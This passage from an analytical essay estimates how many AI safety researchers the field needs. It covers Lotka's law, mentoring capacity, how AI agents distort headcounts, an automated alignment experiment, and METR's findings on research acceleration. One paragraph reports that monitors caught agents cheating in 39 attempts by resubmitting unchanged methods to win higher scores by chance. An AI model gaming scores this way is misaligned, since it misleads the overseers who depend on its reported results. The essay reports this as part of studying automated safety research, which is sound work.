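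The comparison with ITER and the Human Genome Project is weak evidence that a few thousand people would be enough. ITER is unfinished, so its 2,000 engineers and scientists may not be enough. The comparison also leaves out projects of similar size that failed. Geneticists could tell when they had finished sequencing the genome, whereas safety researchers disagree about which work would count towards aligning superintelligent AI.

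Total research effort depends on time as well as headcount. If 3,000 people had worked full-time on the Human Genome Project for all 13 years, they would have put in 39,000 researcher-years. The roughly 600 technical safety researchers of 2025 would need 65 years to put in as many. If their number kept growing by 30% a year, as it did between McAleese's two counts, it would reach 3,000 in about 2031.

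One commenter accepted that a few thousand people might be enough, but thought that having too few would be a much worse mistake than having too many, and that the field could be using its existing resources much faster. The risk of having too few is a good reason to aim above McAleese's minimum, provided that the extra people can do useful work. It doesn't give a target, because the same reasoning would support 5,000 or 50,000.

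It would be fairer to compare the number of AI safety researchers with the number of climate researchers than with the number of green jobs. The UK alone had about 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023, more than 600 times the 1,100 in AI safety worldwide, but as another commenter objected, green jobs aren't research jobs.

### Does a larger field produce more?

McAleese used Lotka's law, a rule about how unevenly researchers publish, to estimate what a larger field would produce:

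Y = C / X^n

The number of researchers who have published X articles is roughly C/Xⁿ, where C is the number who have published one and n is usually about 2. For six months of posts on the Alignment Forum in 2022, McAleese found that n = 2.3 fitted best, with C at about 80. The formula then gives about 80 people with one post, 16 with two and six with three. If n stays the same, doubling C doubles the number of people with each number of posts, and so doubles the total number of posts.

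This result follows from the formula and the assumption that newcomers publish as much as existing researchers. McAleese didn't test it on a field that had doubled. Between 2017 and 2022, the field's posts and preprints grew about twentyfold while the estimated number of technical researchers grew about ninefold, which suggests that output per person can change a lot.

More posts don't necessarily mean more progress. McAleese pointed out that extra researchers help most when they can divide a large problem and work on the parts at the same time. If each step depends on the one before, many researchers will have to wait. He also expected summaries to become more valuable as the number of articles grew.

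If progress depends mainly on a few exceptional people, a larger field helps because it is likely to include more of them. Setting Y to 1 in Lotka's law gives a rough estimate of the most prolific author's output, which is about seven posts when C is 80 and nine when C is 160. Doubling the field raises its top author's output by only about a third. Counting posts is a crude way to measure talent, but the calculation shows why the best work may improve more slowly than total output grows.

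### Experience and mentoring

Fast growth also means many researchers are new. If McAleese's two counts were exact, at least 327 of the 604 technical FTEs in 2025, or 54%, would have joined the field within the previous three years. The true share could be lower because some of the 327 worked at groups his 2022 count missed. Others may have been new to safety but experienced in machine learning.

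Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) recruited 28 "experienced" safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, for their study of AI agents, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The recruits weren't a random sample, but few people in an older field would call someone with 2.5 years of work experienced.

New researchers need supervision from senior researchers. In a comment on McAleese's 2022 post, Thomas Kwa said that the training programme MATS had about six mentors for 31 fellows that summer. At that ratio, the 2,000 research fellows expected in 2026 would need nearly 390 mentors if they all trained at once, or about 130 if each mentor took three groups a year. That is between a fifth and two thirds of the technical researchers McAleese counted in 2025. Mentoring is usually part-time, so it would take fewer FTEs than that, but a shortage of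 mentors could slow the field's growth even if there were plenty of money and applicants.

Many applicants lack the skills that safety employers want, so training more fellows may increase the number of job seekers faster than the number of working researchers.

### Why AI agents make headcounts less informative

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps. The figure can't be added to a count of people, because one agent might be running a long experiment while another spends a few minutes checking a line of code.

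The figure comes from a post that Anthropic published in September. The company also estimated that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, or "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where people and AI collaborate, and none was at AL5.

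Anthropic made these measurements itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. It also acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Agents affect the race argument if they help one kind of research more than the other. Suppose that a safety researcher gets b times as much done with AI as without it, and a capabilities researcher gets c times as much done. Then

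effective safety share = (S / M) × (b / c)

If AI doubles what safety researchers get done and triples what capabilities researchers get done, the effective share of safety researchers falls by a third even though the headcounts haven't changed.

The neglectedness argument depends partly on whether AI agents can work without people. If agents only multiply what each person does, one more safety researcher still adds k / S under logarithmic returns, where S is the number of safety researchers and k is a constant. If agents can do the work of 600 researchers on their own, a field of 600 people has the capacity of 1,200, and one more person adds half as much.

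### An experiment with automated safety researchers

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could do one kind of safety research, training models out of known bad behaviour. They chose ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to requests meant to bypass a model's safeguards.

For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, using one graphics processor. It then saw its score, shared the result with the others and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. Another copy of Claude checked their code before each run.

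The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share achieved = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model's score rose from 60% to 80%, the method achieved half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the test results using a geometric mean, which is zero if a method makes no progress on any one test. They also rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

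Each of the ten problems had a separate test that the agents never saw, and the top-scoring methods improved the models on all ten tests. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans had only one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of about 150, so the agents had more chances of a lucky result. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

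An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

The agents produced 1,601 methods, but many were variations on the same idea. On sycophancy, 98% used the same basic approach. Running more agents may therefore add fewer new ideas than hiring more people with different backgrounds. The monitoring system also caught cheating in 39 of the attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

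Two of the three authors work at Anthropic, so the company is testing its own models, although the authors have published the code and tests. The experiment covered only problems that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also note that researchers at leading companies might have had stronger ideas than the 28 they recruited.

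### Do agents help safety as much as capabilities?

The best evidence on capabilities comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit. METR found that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this share very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

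Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic reported that in one week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. The company called both figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. The figures measure only computing power, and some safety research depends more on human expertise.

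Agents may be less useful for safety research because much of it is hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to cause harm. A company might then release a dangerous model because it wrongly believed it had solved the problem.

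Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short. Some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, so testing a solution to them would take much longer.

Work that still needs people limits the overall gain. By June 2026, Claude was writing so much of Anthropic's code that human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law:

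overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that agents speed up, and s is how many times faster they make it. This may help explain why Anthropic's progress only about doubled even though its staff, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reported being about 12 times as productive. METR also considered the staff's answers very weak evidence.

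Suppose agents speed up some tasks tenfold, and these tasks are 80% of capabilities research but only 50% of safety research. Capabilities research would then go 3.6 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times as fast. The effective safety share would fall by about half, and the number of safety researchers would have to double to restore it.
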